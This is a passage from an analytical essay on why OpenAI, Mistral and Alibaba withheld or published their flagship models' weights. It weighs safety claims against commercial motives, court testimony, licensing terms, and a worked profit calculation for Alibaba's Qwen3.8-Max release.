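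So OpenAI published the weights without solving the detection problem it had described in August. It had never said how good detection had to be or how much misuse was acceptable, so nobody could hold it to a threshold. Nvidia had trained a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters by August, and others had released language models larger than GPT-2 by November. A sceptic might say that OpenAI released GPT-2 because it was out of date, but that also fits a safety motive, since publishing an outdated model adds little risk.

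GPT-2 is still the clearest case of OpenAI withholding a model for safety reasons. OpenAI had no API at the time, and it had published GPT-1's weights the year before, so it probably would have published GPT-2's too if it hadn't been worried about safety. It released them once that worry eased.

OpenAI was also looking for investors at the time. In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, it set up a company that could pay investors a limited profit, according to the timeline in its later reply to Musk. Calling a model too dangerous to publish is a good way to make it sound impressive. But fundraising explains the publicity around the announcement better than it explains why OpenAI publicly released the full model nine months after announcing it.

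### GPT-3 goes on sale

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 OpenAI made it available through an API. OpenAI's three stated reasons for not publishing the weights were income, the cost and difficulty of running such large models, and control over misuse.

OpenAI did act on the third. It started with a private beta, and when it reviewed customers' applications, it considered who would use them and how open-ended they were. It judged a tool that turned any prompt into unlimited text riskier than one that limited the length of the output and had a person check it. Rejecting a paying customer costs money, so this is some evidence that the worry was sincere. The evidence is modest because a company with a new and expensive service also has ordinary business reasons to start with a few customers.

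The controls also kept out people who might have found problems. OpenAI offered academics access to study misuse and bias, but said it was starting with "a very limited number" and already had tens of thousands of applicants. Since November 2019, anyone with suitable hardware had been able to study GPT-2 without asking. This time OpenAI set no date for reconsidering whether to publish the weights.

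In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. OpenAI (2020) stressed that other customers kept their API access. Licensing a model to one large company is compatible with worrying about misuse, because one company is far easier to hold responsible than an anonymous public. The license also gave OpenAI an obvious commercial reason to keep the weights private, since Microsoft would have had little reason to pay for a model anyone could download.

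Musk's lawyers later argued that Microsoft had pushed OpenAI towards commercializing its work. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes their account of internal documents. They wrote that Microsoft's board approved a $2 billion investment but then settled on $1 billion, hoping that the smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". They also said that Microsoft told Altman years later that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure another $10 billion. This account comes from the plaintiff's lawyers, who chose what to quote.

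Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that Microsoft played no role in the decision to create a for-profit company, according to *Live updates*, the local television station KTVU's running coverage of the trial. Both accounts could be true, since an investor can demand revenue without choosing the company's legal structure. Neither mentions GPT-3's weights. Altman testified that Microsoft could commercialise OpenAI's work only as far as OpenAI did, so if OpenAI held something back for safety, Microsoft wouldn't get it either. That would have left OpenAI free to withhold a dangerous model altogether, though it would have lost the income from it.

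### Did the income serve safety?

OpenAI has responded to the charge of greed by saying that API income helped pay for safety work. In its 2024 post, it added that its founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. The nonprofit has received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. In December 2018, Musk also told OpenAI that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

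A developer can reasonably seek revenue for the sake of safety. Someone who thinks that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that careful people should be among those building it, must want those people to have the money to do so. A laboratory that can't afford to train frontier models will also find it harder to study what can go wrong with them. If OpenAI's leaders believed this, safety was one reason they wanted API revenue.

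But under the same-decision test, this isn't a safety reason for withholding GPT-3, because OpenAI would have had the same reason to keep the weights of a completely harmless model private, since that would also have brought in money. The argument could also justify withholding models indefinitely, since it applies to every model that sells, and some of the income goes towards building more powerful ones.

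The strength of this argument as an excuse for OpenAI therefore depends on how much of the money went to safety. Jeremy Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, testified in May 2026 that about 200 people there worked on safety and that in his experience the company had not put profit first. He joined the board in 2024 and was a defence witness, so his testimony is weak evidence of how OpenAI spent its first API revenue.

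We can't tell from the outside whether safety concerns alone would have led OpenAI to withhold GPT-3's weights. OpenAI had withheld a much weaker model the year before, when it had no product to protect, which suggests that it would at least have delayed releasing GPT-3's weights. But it also had a paying partner and needed billions of dollars, so its commercial interests suggest that it would have kept the weights private even if it had expected no misuse. Most likely, either reason alone would have been enough at first. The commercial reason was more likely to last, because nothing OpenAI learned about misuse would remove it.

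### The plan to publish a model like GPT-3

By 2022 OpenAI's leaders were considering open weights again. On 1 October Altman told the board by email that he wanted to create and release a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does", referring to Stability AI, which was known for open releases. He expected the release to discourage others from publishing similar models and to make it harder for new competitors to raise money.

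Willison (2026) posted this passage from the court record in July without saying which side had filed it. That matters less because the email isn't flattering. Altman probably meant what he wrote, since he was writing privately to a nonprofit's board, which could remove him and was an odd audience for a boast about depriving rivals of funding.

Messages between Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, show the same concern. Heath found them among thousands of pages the court unsealed before the trial. Sutskever worried in 2022 that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and was "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Murati thought OpenAI should get its technology to as many developers as possible, partly to keep its lead and reduce competition. But she added that rushing out a release within weeks just because Stability was about to publish something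 similar was "not in line at all with my motivations".

These messages count against the safety explanation. Two years after OpenAI declined to publish GPT-3, its chief executive was ready to publish a model about as capable, and the benefit he described to the board was commercial. GPT-3's weights stayed private, but it's hard to believe that danger was still the main reason.

They are weaker evidence about the original decision. OpenAI may have learned from two years of running the API that people misused GPT-3 less than it had feared, as it had learned about GPT-2 after nine months. A release by Stability would also have lowered the marginal risk of a similar one by OpenAI, although Altman didn't make that argument in the passage Willison quotes. OpenAI still published no new open-weight language model until 2025.

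The plan also shows that a developer can publish weights for competitive reasons, because a good free model takes customers and investors away from anyone trying to sell a slightly worse one. So if OpenAI had released the model in 2022, the release would have been weak evidence of generosity.

### GPT-4 and competitive secrecy

OpenAI had stopped publishing its best models' weights in 2020, and with GPT-4 in March 2023 it also withheld details of how it built the model. In the technical report, OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons for leaving out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used, how it had assembled the training data, and the training method. It had disclosed the number of parameters in both GPT-2 and GPT-3.

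The usual safety argument for withholding weights doesn't cover details such as a model's size and training data. Knowing how many parameters GPT-4 has doesn't let anyone run it or train away its refusals, and a description of its training data doesn't help much either. A developer could therefore be right to withhold its weights for safety and still have no safety reason to hide these details.

A separate safety argument for keeping methods secret is that detailed instructions could help another laboratory build an equally capable model with fewer precautions. This is close to Sutskever's reasoning in 2016. The argument is strongest for new training techniques and weakest for a plain account of where the data came from. Even where the argument is strongest, secrecy for safety is very hard to distinguish from commercial secrecy, because both keep the same information from the same people.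 A rival that can't copy OpenAI's method will take longer to build either a dangerous model or a competing product.

Secrecy carries safety risks too. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about what was in GPT-4's training set, and other critics said the lack of detail made it harder to develop safeguards. A developer worried only about reckless competitors could still share its methods in confidence with outside researchers. OpenAI knew how such an arrangement could work, because in 2019 it had given partners the unreleased GPT-2 and written a standard legal agreement for sharing models between organisations.

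Sutskever defended the new policy in an interview with The Verge that week. Asked about OpenAI's earlier openness, he said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong", and cited how powerful AI would eventually become (Fortune, 2023). He has also said he expects it to be obvious to everyone within a few years that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise". These are predictions about future models, and they don't show that describing GPT-4 would have been dangerous.

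Sutskever was much more direct in a talk at Stanford. In a clip from April 2023, Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), the interviewer asks whether OpenAI closed its models for safety or because it needed money from Microsoft or others. According to the transcript, Sutskever answered that capabilities were "still not that high", that safety was not yet the reason, and that the field was "indeed in the competitive phase". He expected that to change as models improved, and gave the example of an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, from renting the space to running the experiments. He thought it would be "obviously irresponsible" to open-source models beyond some such level, though people could debate where it lay.

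This interview is the best single piece of evidence about OpenAI's motive in this period. OpenAI's chief scientist believed in the long-term safety case, but he publicly declined to give safety as the main reason when the interviewer offered him that more respectable answer. On his account, OpenAI would have closed its models in 2023 even without the safety concern, which probably would not have been enough by itself. He was speaking off the cuff, however, and was only one of the people who decided. The technical report, which OpenAI had more time to word, cited both commercial and safety reasons.

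Sutskever's answer is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold GPT-2 for safety. GPT-4 was far more capable, yet he now said that capabilities weren't high enough for safety to be the main reason for closing a model. OpenAI may have learned from GPT-2 that easily produced fake text did less damage than it had feared, and started worrying about much worse things that GPT-4 couldn't yet do. If so, OpenAI raised the level of danger that would justify closing a model at about the time it gained another reason to close them.

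### What the court decided

At the trial, the two sides argued mostly about whether OpenAI had promised to be open. Musk testified that the "open" in the name stood for open source, Robertson reported in The Verge. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors that no record existed of any promise to Musk to open-source everything, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Musk's lawyer Steven Molo replied in his closing argument that OpenAI's founding charter had required it to open-source its technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

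The original wording of OpenAI's founding document is unclear. The Verge quotes articles of incorporation from December 2015 under which OpenAI would seek to distribute its technology "for the public benefit when applicable". The quoted passage does not mention open source. But according to KTVU's summary of OpenAI's closing argument, OpenAI publicly amended the document in 2022 to remove the words "open source". The Verge may therefore have quoted the later wording.

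According to the same summary, OpenAI dropped the words to avoid speeding up its competitors' progress. KTVU was paraphrasing in real time, so the exact phrasing is uncertain. The point about a public amendment helped OpenAI, whose lawyers were arguing that Musk had waited too long to sue. The reason for the amendment reflected poorly on OpenAI, which makes it more credible. It could still be a safety reason if OpenAI feared less careful competitors, but Altman's email to the board that October suggests he was thinking at least as much about competitors' funding.

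On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. Because the ruling was based on the filing deadline, the court did not have to decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to be open, or why it had stopped publishing its models.

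## Mistral and its paid models

Like OpenAI, Mistral has kept some of its best models closed, but it doesn't appear to have ever said that they were too dangerous to publish. According to Contrary Research, Mistral's founders were frustrated by the AI industry's shift to proprietary models, and in 2021 they began discussing how to steer the industry back towards open source. But three months after their first release, they were selling a better model and keeping its weights private.

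### From Mistral 7B to Large 4

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 under Apache 2.0, a standard software license that lets anyone use, change and sell the model. The company has since switched between open and closed releases several times.

| Date | Model | What the public could get |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Weights, Apache 2.0 |
| December 2023 | Medium | API access only |
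| February 2024 | Large | API access only |
| July 2024 | Large 2 | Weights, for research and non-commercial use |
| May 2025 | Medium 3 | API access only |
| December 2025 | Large 3 | Weights, Apache 2.0 |
| March 2026 | Small 4 | Weights, Apache 2.0 |
| October 2026 | Large 4 | API access for three weeks, then weights with a limit on hosting companies |

DAIR.AI's summary *Mistral Large* describes the first Large as a closed flagship that Mistral ranked second only to GPT-4 among models available through an API. Mistral released its next flagship, Large 2, for download in July 2024, but companies had to buy a license to use it commercially. The license let Mistral charge companies but did almost nothing to prevent misuse, since anyone could download the model.

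Despite its name, Medium 3 was Mistral's best general model when it came out. Mistral did not release the weights publicly but offered to install the model on paying customers' own servers. In the same announcement, it hinted that an open large model would follow within weeks, but the release took seven months. Mistral (2025) called that model, Large 3, "our most capable model to date" and released it under the same license as Mistral 7B. Mistral (2026) also used that license for Small 4, describing the release as "continuing our commitment to open, accessible, and customizable AI".

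In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed copy of an older model whose weights Mistral had meant to keep private. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on X, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" and told people to stay tuned for better models. On the page hosting the files, he suggested that the uploader consider crediting Mistral. He didn't seem worried about what people would do with the model, though because it was old, he also had little to lose commercially.

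### What Mensch says about selling models

When Mistral launched its Large model, Mensch told Le Monde that commercial activity would pay for its expensive research and that the company would keep two product ranges. Income was the only reason he gave, whereas OpenAI had listed income first and then added reasons about hardware and misuse when it explained why it sold access to GPT-3.

He has said much less about how Mistral decides which model goes into which range. In McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn*, he says the open-source strategy quickly made the company known and created "enormous demand". Mistral was using that demand to get feedback on its products. On this account, the free models advertise the paid ones, which is roughly how Mistral worked in its first year.

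By January 2026, Arthur Mensch was putting less weight on the models themselves. Stellar Moments' *Arthur Mensch on Why AI's Real Value Lies in Customization, Not Models* (2026) summarises an Axios interview at Davos in which he said the value lay in customising models and controlling how they run. If he's right, Mistral loses less by publishing a flagship, because customers still pay for the work around it. The claim suited Mistral, which had given away Large 3 a month earlier, but it also fits the company's results. According to the same summary, Mistral's revenue was 20 times that of the previous February.

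### The Microsoft deal

On 26 February 2024, the day it launched Large, Mistral announced a multi-year partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would provide computing power for training and running Mistral's models and sell access to them through Azure, its cloud service. The companies also planned to explore building models for particular customers, including European governments. Microsoft invested €15 million, which would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round.

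The deal gave Mistral computing power and a route to Azure's corporate customers. Microsoft gained another strong supplier of models at a time when regulators were already examining how close it was to OpenAI. The European Commission soon said it would analyse this agreement too. In April the UK's Competition and Markets Authority asked for comments on whether the deal was a merger it could review, and in May it decided the deal was not. Both regulators wanted to know whether Microsoft was gaining too much influence over Mistral, not why Mistral had kept Large's weights private.

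In theory, a partner like Microsoft could push a developer towards closed models without asking for them. A cloud company takes a share of what its customers pay for access to a closed model. Once the weights are public, those customers can run the model on anyone's machines, so the cloud company has a reason to offer better terms for a model that rivals can't host. A developer short of computing power would find it hard to refuse such an offer.

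But a cloud company also earns money when customers rent its machines to run a free model, and under a license like Apache 2.0 it doesn't have to pay the developer anything. It should therefore care most about closed models that only it can sell. Mistral Large was not exclusive to one cloud company. Amazon's cloud offered it by April 2024, and Mensch told McKinsey that customers could use Mistral's models with any cloud provider.

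The timing doesn't suggest that Microsoft was the reason either. ChangeRadar's *Mistral*, a tracker of changes to AI services, lists the first Mistral Medium under a December 2023 version number, and Mistral sold that model only through its API. Mistral was therefore withholding its best model at least two months before it announced the Microsoft deal. The companies may have been negotiating by then, but Microsoft's €15 million investment was small next to the roughly €385 million that Mistral raised from other investors that December.

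Microsoft has since sold an open Mistral flagship, Large 3, which it advertised as "Fully Open and Apache 2.0 licensed." It told customers that they could export the weights and run them elsewhere, and it charged $0.50 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $1.50 per million output tokens to run the model for them. This was almost two years later, so it doesn't prove what Microsoft wanted in 2024, but nothing public shows that Microsoft asked Mistral to withhold Large. The evidence suggests that Microsoft profited from a decision Mistral had already made for its own reasons.

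### Mensch on catastrophic risk

In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Mensch argued that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the general models on which companies build products. In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), he compared these models to the programming language C, which nobody regulates even though people can use it to write malware. In April 2024, he told the New York Times that he didn't believe in artificial general intelligence and called the industry's fascination with AI outsmarting humans "very religious" (Fortune, 2024).

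Mensch hasn't softened his position since. Le Monde's *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, he called the warnings of Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "mostly distraction tactics". He thought the real near-term risk was AI's influence on how people think and vote. In a speech at the summit, quoted in European Business Magazine's *What Happened at the AI Summit in Delhi*, he warned of "too much concentration of power" in three or four enormous companies. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's co-founder and chief scientist, made a similar argument when the company launched Large 3, saying in *Mistral closes in on Big AI rivals* that Mistral doesn't want "only a couple of big labs" to control AI.

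Mensch's main worry about AI is concentration of power. That is a reason to publish weights, so it makes keeping Large and Medium 3 closed harder to justify. He could reply that a European company selling closed models still gives customers one more choice.

Mensch had an interest in making these statements. Mistral was arguing for lighter rules on general models, and calling one of them too dangerous to publish would have undermined its case. Mensch may worry more than he admits, but Mistral's conduct is consistent with what he says. It published Large 2, responded casually to the leak, and later released Large 3 under a license with no restrictions on use. In its own register, Mistral classes Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model", without the words "systemic risk" that the EU's AI Act attaches to the most capable models.

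By the same-decision test, commercial reasons alone were probably enough for Mistral to withhold Large and Medium 3. A developer founded to promote open AI may therefore close its flagship because it needs the money, without any fear of catastrophe. This doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere about GPT-3, since two companies can do the same thing for different reasons.

### The three-week wait for Large 4

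In October 2026, Mistral came closest to giving a safety reason for holding back weights. It opened the API preview of Large 4 on 6 October and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. Until then, security companies, vetted partners and state authorities would look for dangerous weaknesses in a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". That was the right version to test because attackers with the weights could remove the restrictions.

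Mistral also needed the time to finish the model. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral planned to continue reinforcement learning, training in which a model improves through trial and error, and to tune the final version before release. Stanciuc reported that the extra training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding skill, from 28% to 41%. Mistral would probably have waited even if it had expected no misuse. It also announced the release date before the outside testing was over, without naming any result that would make it cancel the release.

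Maier (2026) writes in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, a commentary on the release, that Mistral saw some misuse for cyberattacks in its live traffic during the preview and is adjusting its safeguards.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, adds that Mistral planned to tighten them over the coming months. Mistral therefore published the weights despite seeing misuse, and left part of the repair for later, when it could no longer update everyone's copy. By contrast, in 2019 OpenAI cited the lack of strong evidence of misuse as a reason to release GPT-2.

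Mistral reported that the released model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, up from about 95% in the preview, and called this the highest rate it had measured among open models. Maier points out that these figures don't measure how easily someone could remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

Mistral has a better defence based on marginal risk, because attackers could already download models at least as capable as Large 4. On the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which tests how well models find, reproduce and fix security flaws, Large 4 scored 51%. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 57% and 56%.

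Mistral also markets Large 4 as a model that doesn't refuse security work. In its launch post, Mistral boasts that Large 4 scored 82% on a test of reproducing and patching real software flaws, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Security teams need to reproduce a flaw before they can be sure they have fixed it, but attackers need the same skill. Mistral chose to publish a model with that skill partly because defenders would pay for one that doesn't refuse.

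### What the new license protects

Mistral published the weights of Large 4 under its Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License. Cornelißen explains that anyone can use, change and pass on the model, and that most companies can also use it commercially without asking. But a company that runs a business giving customers access to hosted models, either directly or through an affiliate, needs a separate license from Mistral for all commercial use.

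Unlike the revenue clause in Muse Spark Open's license, this one has no income threshold, so it covers a small European hosting company as well as Amazon. A company can build Large 4 into its own software as long as its customers don't get "meaningful control over the inputs". The license doesn't define how much control that is, so a company selling a fairly open-ended chatbot may not know whether it needs permission.

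The clause protects Mistral's API income but does nothing to prevent dangerous use. It also means that Microsoft, which offers Large 4 on its cloud too, needs Mistral's permission to host the model. Microsoft could have hosted the Apache-licensed Large 3 without permission. A cloud partner dictating Mistral's licensing would be very unlikely to have asked for this new requirement.

Mistral's prices fell as well. According to Cornelißen, the API's list price at the start of the preview was $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens. After the weights came out, those prices were $0.70 and $2.10. The drop fits the idea that a developer can charge more while nobody else has the weights, but the hosting clause still limits who can undercut Mistral, and competition from cheaper models may have mattered more.

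### Why Mistral returned to open flagships

Mistral kept Large closed, then published the much more capable Large 3 less than two years later. If it had withheld Large on safety grounds, it would have had to explain why it could publish a stronger model. Mistral had made no such safety claim, so the reversal needs a commercial explanation. The main candidates are European customers, Chinese competitors and new investors.

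Many European organisations want models they can run themselves, so that their data stays in-house and no foreign supplier can cut them off. In May 2026 Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry that the next two years would decide whether Europe kept a meaningful share of AI's economic value or ended up buying AI from American and Chinese suppliers, according to The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers* (2026). Mistral makes the same pitch for Large 4 in cybersecurity, where losing access to a model during an attack could be a serious risk.

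This demand explains why Mistral gives weights to customers, but only partly explains why it publishes them. Mistral had already shown with Medium 3 that it could install a model on a customer's servers without making it public. But public weights also let buyers try the model before paying and keep using it if Mistral goes bankrupt or changes its terms.

Chinese competition explains the public release better. In March 2025, two months after the Chinese developer DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with an open model, Mensch described a renewed focus on open source as a way to compete with it (Goldman, 2025, *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*). A customer who can download a strong Chinese model for free has little reason to pay for a weaker closed one. Lambert finds that Western open-weight models get far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and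 performance, and Mistral can compete for those users only by publishing weights. It also faces American competition for them, since Meta released Muse Spark Open while Large 4 was still in preview.

The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because Mistral kept Medium 3 closed two months after Mensch's interview. Mistral may have needed the income while it trained a larger model, or the renewed focus may at first have applied only to smaller models.

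Mistral's new investors are more likely to have paid for its change of direction than to have caused it, because Mensch announced the change six months before the first of their two funding rounds. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, led that round of more than $2 billion in September 2025, according to Telecom Live's *Mistral sees AI as utility, emphasis more on efficiency*. Samsung Electronics led the second, of €3 billion, a year later, according to CEOInterviews.AI's profile *Arthur Mensch*. Each round closed shortly before Mistral released an open flagship model, and the money must have made it easier to give the model away. The investors also expect a return. In May 2026 Mistral was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year, The French Tech Journal reported, and the hosting clause in Large 4's license is one way to protect that income.

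Competition could also lead Mistral to close its flagship again. Large 4 scored 26 on Artificial Analysis's general index, compared with 32 for both DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, and few customers would pay extra for exclusive access to a model when better ones are free. Keeping a model closed would be worth much more to Mistral if the model clearly beat the Chinese ones. Releasing such a model would be a harder test of Mistral's stated commitment to building the world's most capable models "and releasing them openly".

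## Alibaba's Qwen Max models, closed, opened and closed again

In August 2026, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, then the flagship of Max, the top line in its Qwen family. In November it launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights, a change Mistral might make next. The history of the Max line is more informative than a comparison between two companies, because the policy on weights went from closed to open and back while the owner and the cloud business behind the models stayed the same.

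### From Qwen3-Max to Qwen4-Max

Qwen's reputation for openness comes from its smaller models. *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* (Lv, 2026) reports that Alibaba kept the Max line closed until August 2026, so launching Qwen3-Max without weights in September 2025 followed its usual policy. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the newest model with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3.8-Max is the only earlier Max model whose weights Alibaba released. Alibaba's decision to release weights in August therefore needs explaining at least as much as its decision to withhold them in November.

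| Date | Model | What the public could get |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed access only |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed access only |
| 20 May 2026 (announced) | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed access only |
| 3 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Closed access, then weights the following week |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed access only |

Even in August, the version Alibaba released for download had fewer features than the one it sold. The downloadable version handles only text and must write out its reasoning before answering. The paid version also reads images, can skip the reasoning, accepts a million tokens by default and comes with built-in tools. On the download page, Qwen recommends using the model through an API "for streamlined integration".

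Alibaba began a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and launched the model five days later. Park found no Qwen4 weights of any size on Hugging Face the day after the launch (*Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, 2026). Alibaba had promised to open smaller versions soon, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), but it had not promised to open Max.

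### What Alibaba said about its reasons

Alibaba said little about why it opened Qwen3.8-Max. On the download page, Qwen wrote only that the release followed "widespread community adoption" of its 3.5 and 3.6 models. Journalists attributed the decision to competition. Lv noted that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers had shown that cheap open models could win market share. Lv thought Alibaba was giving up some API profit for more influence over how people build AI agents. Fortune reported that Moonshot's open Kimi K3, launched on 16 July, had attracted more attention than any model since DeepSeek's R1. Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max 18 days later and said that it narrowly beat Kimi K3 on key benchmarks.

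Eighteen days isn't long to reverse a policy and write a new license, so Alibaba may have planned the release before Kimi K3 appeared. That would weaken the link to Moonshot but not the broader competitive explanation, since DeepSeek had been winning users with open models for more than a year.

Alibaba doesn't appear to have given a reason for keeping Qwen4-Max closed. According to Park, the launch post ended by calling Max just the first look at Qwen4 and promising smaller open models from the same generation. Alibaba was selling the flagship first and leaving the free models for later. Its cloud division had cited low downloads when it kept version 3.5 of the Omni model closed, but that reason would be hard to apply to the Qwen family as a whole. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads and over 300,000 derivative models for the family, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B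 Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Few developers can run a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, so the Max weights may have been much less popular than the small ones, which could have been an unstated reason for the decision.

Alibaba also does not appear to have cited a risk threshold at any of these steps. The download page for Qwen3.8-Max lists results on 31 benchmarks, covering coding, office work, law, finance and health, but none measures how much the model would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Alibaba said more about safety when it launched Qwen4-Max, but presented it as a product feature, not as a reason to withhold the weights.

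Several Qwen executives resigned in early 2026, according to Wikipedia. Max was already closed when they left, and Alibaba opened it several months later, so new managers did not close a line that their predecessors had kept open.

Alibaba's revenue targets are a likelier influence. In May 2026, according to Alibaba Cloud, chief executive Eddie Wu expected annual recurring revenue from models and related services to pass 10 billion yuan, about $1.4 billion, in the June quarter. (This figure is usually one month's subscription and usage income multiplied by twelve.) Such a public target gives Alibaba good reason to sell access to its best model. But Alibaba opened its flagship only weeks after the quarter ended, so the target can't fully explain its choices.

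### How an open model costs and earns money

The price of a closed model covers the cost of running it and contributes to the cost of training it. Once the weights are public, another company can run the model on its own servers and sell access. That company didn't pay for the training, so it can charge less and still make a profit. Some customers will move to it, others will run the model themselves, and the developer may have to cut its price to keep the rest.

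A strong open model from a rival has a similar effect, since customers can switch to it. Lv reports that some analysts expected capable open models to make it hard for closed developers in general to keep API prices high. Alibaba's prices were already low by American standards. It charged about $6 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8-Max, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The gains from openness arrive more slowly. A programmer might try a small Qwen model on a laptop, build a product around it and learn its quirks. If the product succeeds, the programmer may need a stronger model or more computing power, and Alibaba sells both. According to Forkast, Alibaba made money from open models this way until August 2026, charging for its cloud platform while letting people run the models elsewhere for free.

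In March, the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, described a stronger version of this. According to AI Central's summary, the USCC says open models attract developers, who then become locked into Chinese cloud services. It is plausible that open models attract developers, but the lock-in is less plausible, because one of the main attractions of open weights is that people can move them to another cloud.

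Alibaba can also earn money from people who never use its API, if they rent servers from its cloud division to run Qwen, or even Kimi. That division took in $4.15 billion in the first quarter of 2025, about three times the *annual* revenue Wu expected from models and related services a year later. So Alibaba can afford to give away a model more easily than Mistral. But it earns no server rent when an American company runs Qwen on Amazon's machines.

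### How many new customers would pay for an open release?

A rough calculation shows how these effects combine. It uses Alibaba's actual prices for Qwen3.8-Max, which were $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. All the other numbers are assumptions.

Suppose Alibaba has 10,000 API customers, and each uses 800 million input tokens and 200 million output tokens a month. Each customer then pays 800 × $2 + 200 × $6 = $2,800. If serving each customer costs Alibaba $1,400, its monthly profit before training costs is 10,000 × $1,400 = $14 million.

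Alibaba then publishes the weights, and 3,000 customers leave the API. Of those, 1,000 rent Alibaba's servers to run the model themselves, which earns the company $500 each. To keep the other 7,000, Alibaba cuts its prices by 10%, so each now pays $2,520 and brings in a profit of $1,120. The number of new API customers Alibaba needs to get back to where it started is:

n = (N × m − K × m′ − H × c) / m′

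Here N is the original number of customers and m is the profit on each. K is the number who stay and m′ is the profit on each after the price cut. H is the number who rent servers instead, and c is the profit on each of them. This gives:

n = ($14,000,000 − $7,840,000 − $500,000) / $1,120 ≈ 5,054

Alibaba has lost 3,000 API customers but needs about 5,000 new ones, because the price cut also reduces its profit on the customers who stayed. The number it needs depends heavily on the size of the cut.

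| Price cut after release | Monthly profit per API customer | New customers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,400 | about 2,640 |
| 10% | $1,120 | about 5,050 |
| 25% | $700 | about 12,290 |

If one download in a thousand led to a new paying customer, the middle row would require about 5 million downloads. That is below the average for a Qwen model, based on Alibaba's totals of 3 billion downloads and 460 models. But small models probably account for most of those downloads, and automated systems often download the same files repeatedly.

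The new customers also have to be ones that Alibaba wouldn't have won with a smaller free model. This is a serious problem for the case for opening Max, because most programmers who want to experiment will try Qwen3.8-27B instead. That model has about a ninetieth as many parameters, and Alibaba says it can run on consumer hardware. Alibaba released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. The obvious commercial policy is to open the small models and sell the big one, as Alibaba did before August and has promised to do with Qwen4.

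The calculation changes if Alibaba would have suffered these losses anyway. Suppose Kimi K3 had already taken the 3,000 customers and forced Alibaba to cut its prices by 10%. Alibaba would then be earning $7.84 million a month with its weights still private. If publishing them drove away no more customers and required no further price cut, a single new customer would make the release profitable. In practice, Alibaba would probably lose some of the remaining 7,000, but it would need far fewer new customers to break even than in the earlier case. This is the best commercial explanation for the August release.

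### The Qwen3.8-Max license

Alibaba also changed its license terms. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) contrasts the custom Qwen3.8-Max License with the Apache 2.0 license that Alibaba had used for earlier open models. The new license puts two main conditions on large companies.

| Who | Above what level | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Any company using the model in a commercial product | 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display the model's name |
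| A company that sells access to models, or an "AI work assistant" | $50 million in revenue over any 12 consecutive months | Get a separate license from Alibaba |

Because the $50 million threshold is annual, a hosting company needs Alibaba's permission once it averages about $4.2 million a month, well below the $20 million a month at which it has to display the name.

Accounts differ on which revenue counts towards the $50 million, which matters much more to a company like Amazon than to a startup. Forkast and eWeek describe the aggregate revenue of the business, so a huge company with a tiny hosting service would exceed the threshold. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes only revenue from services built on the model.

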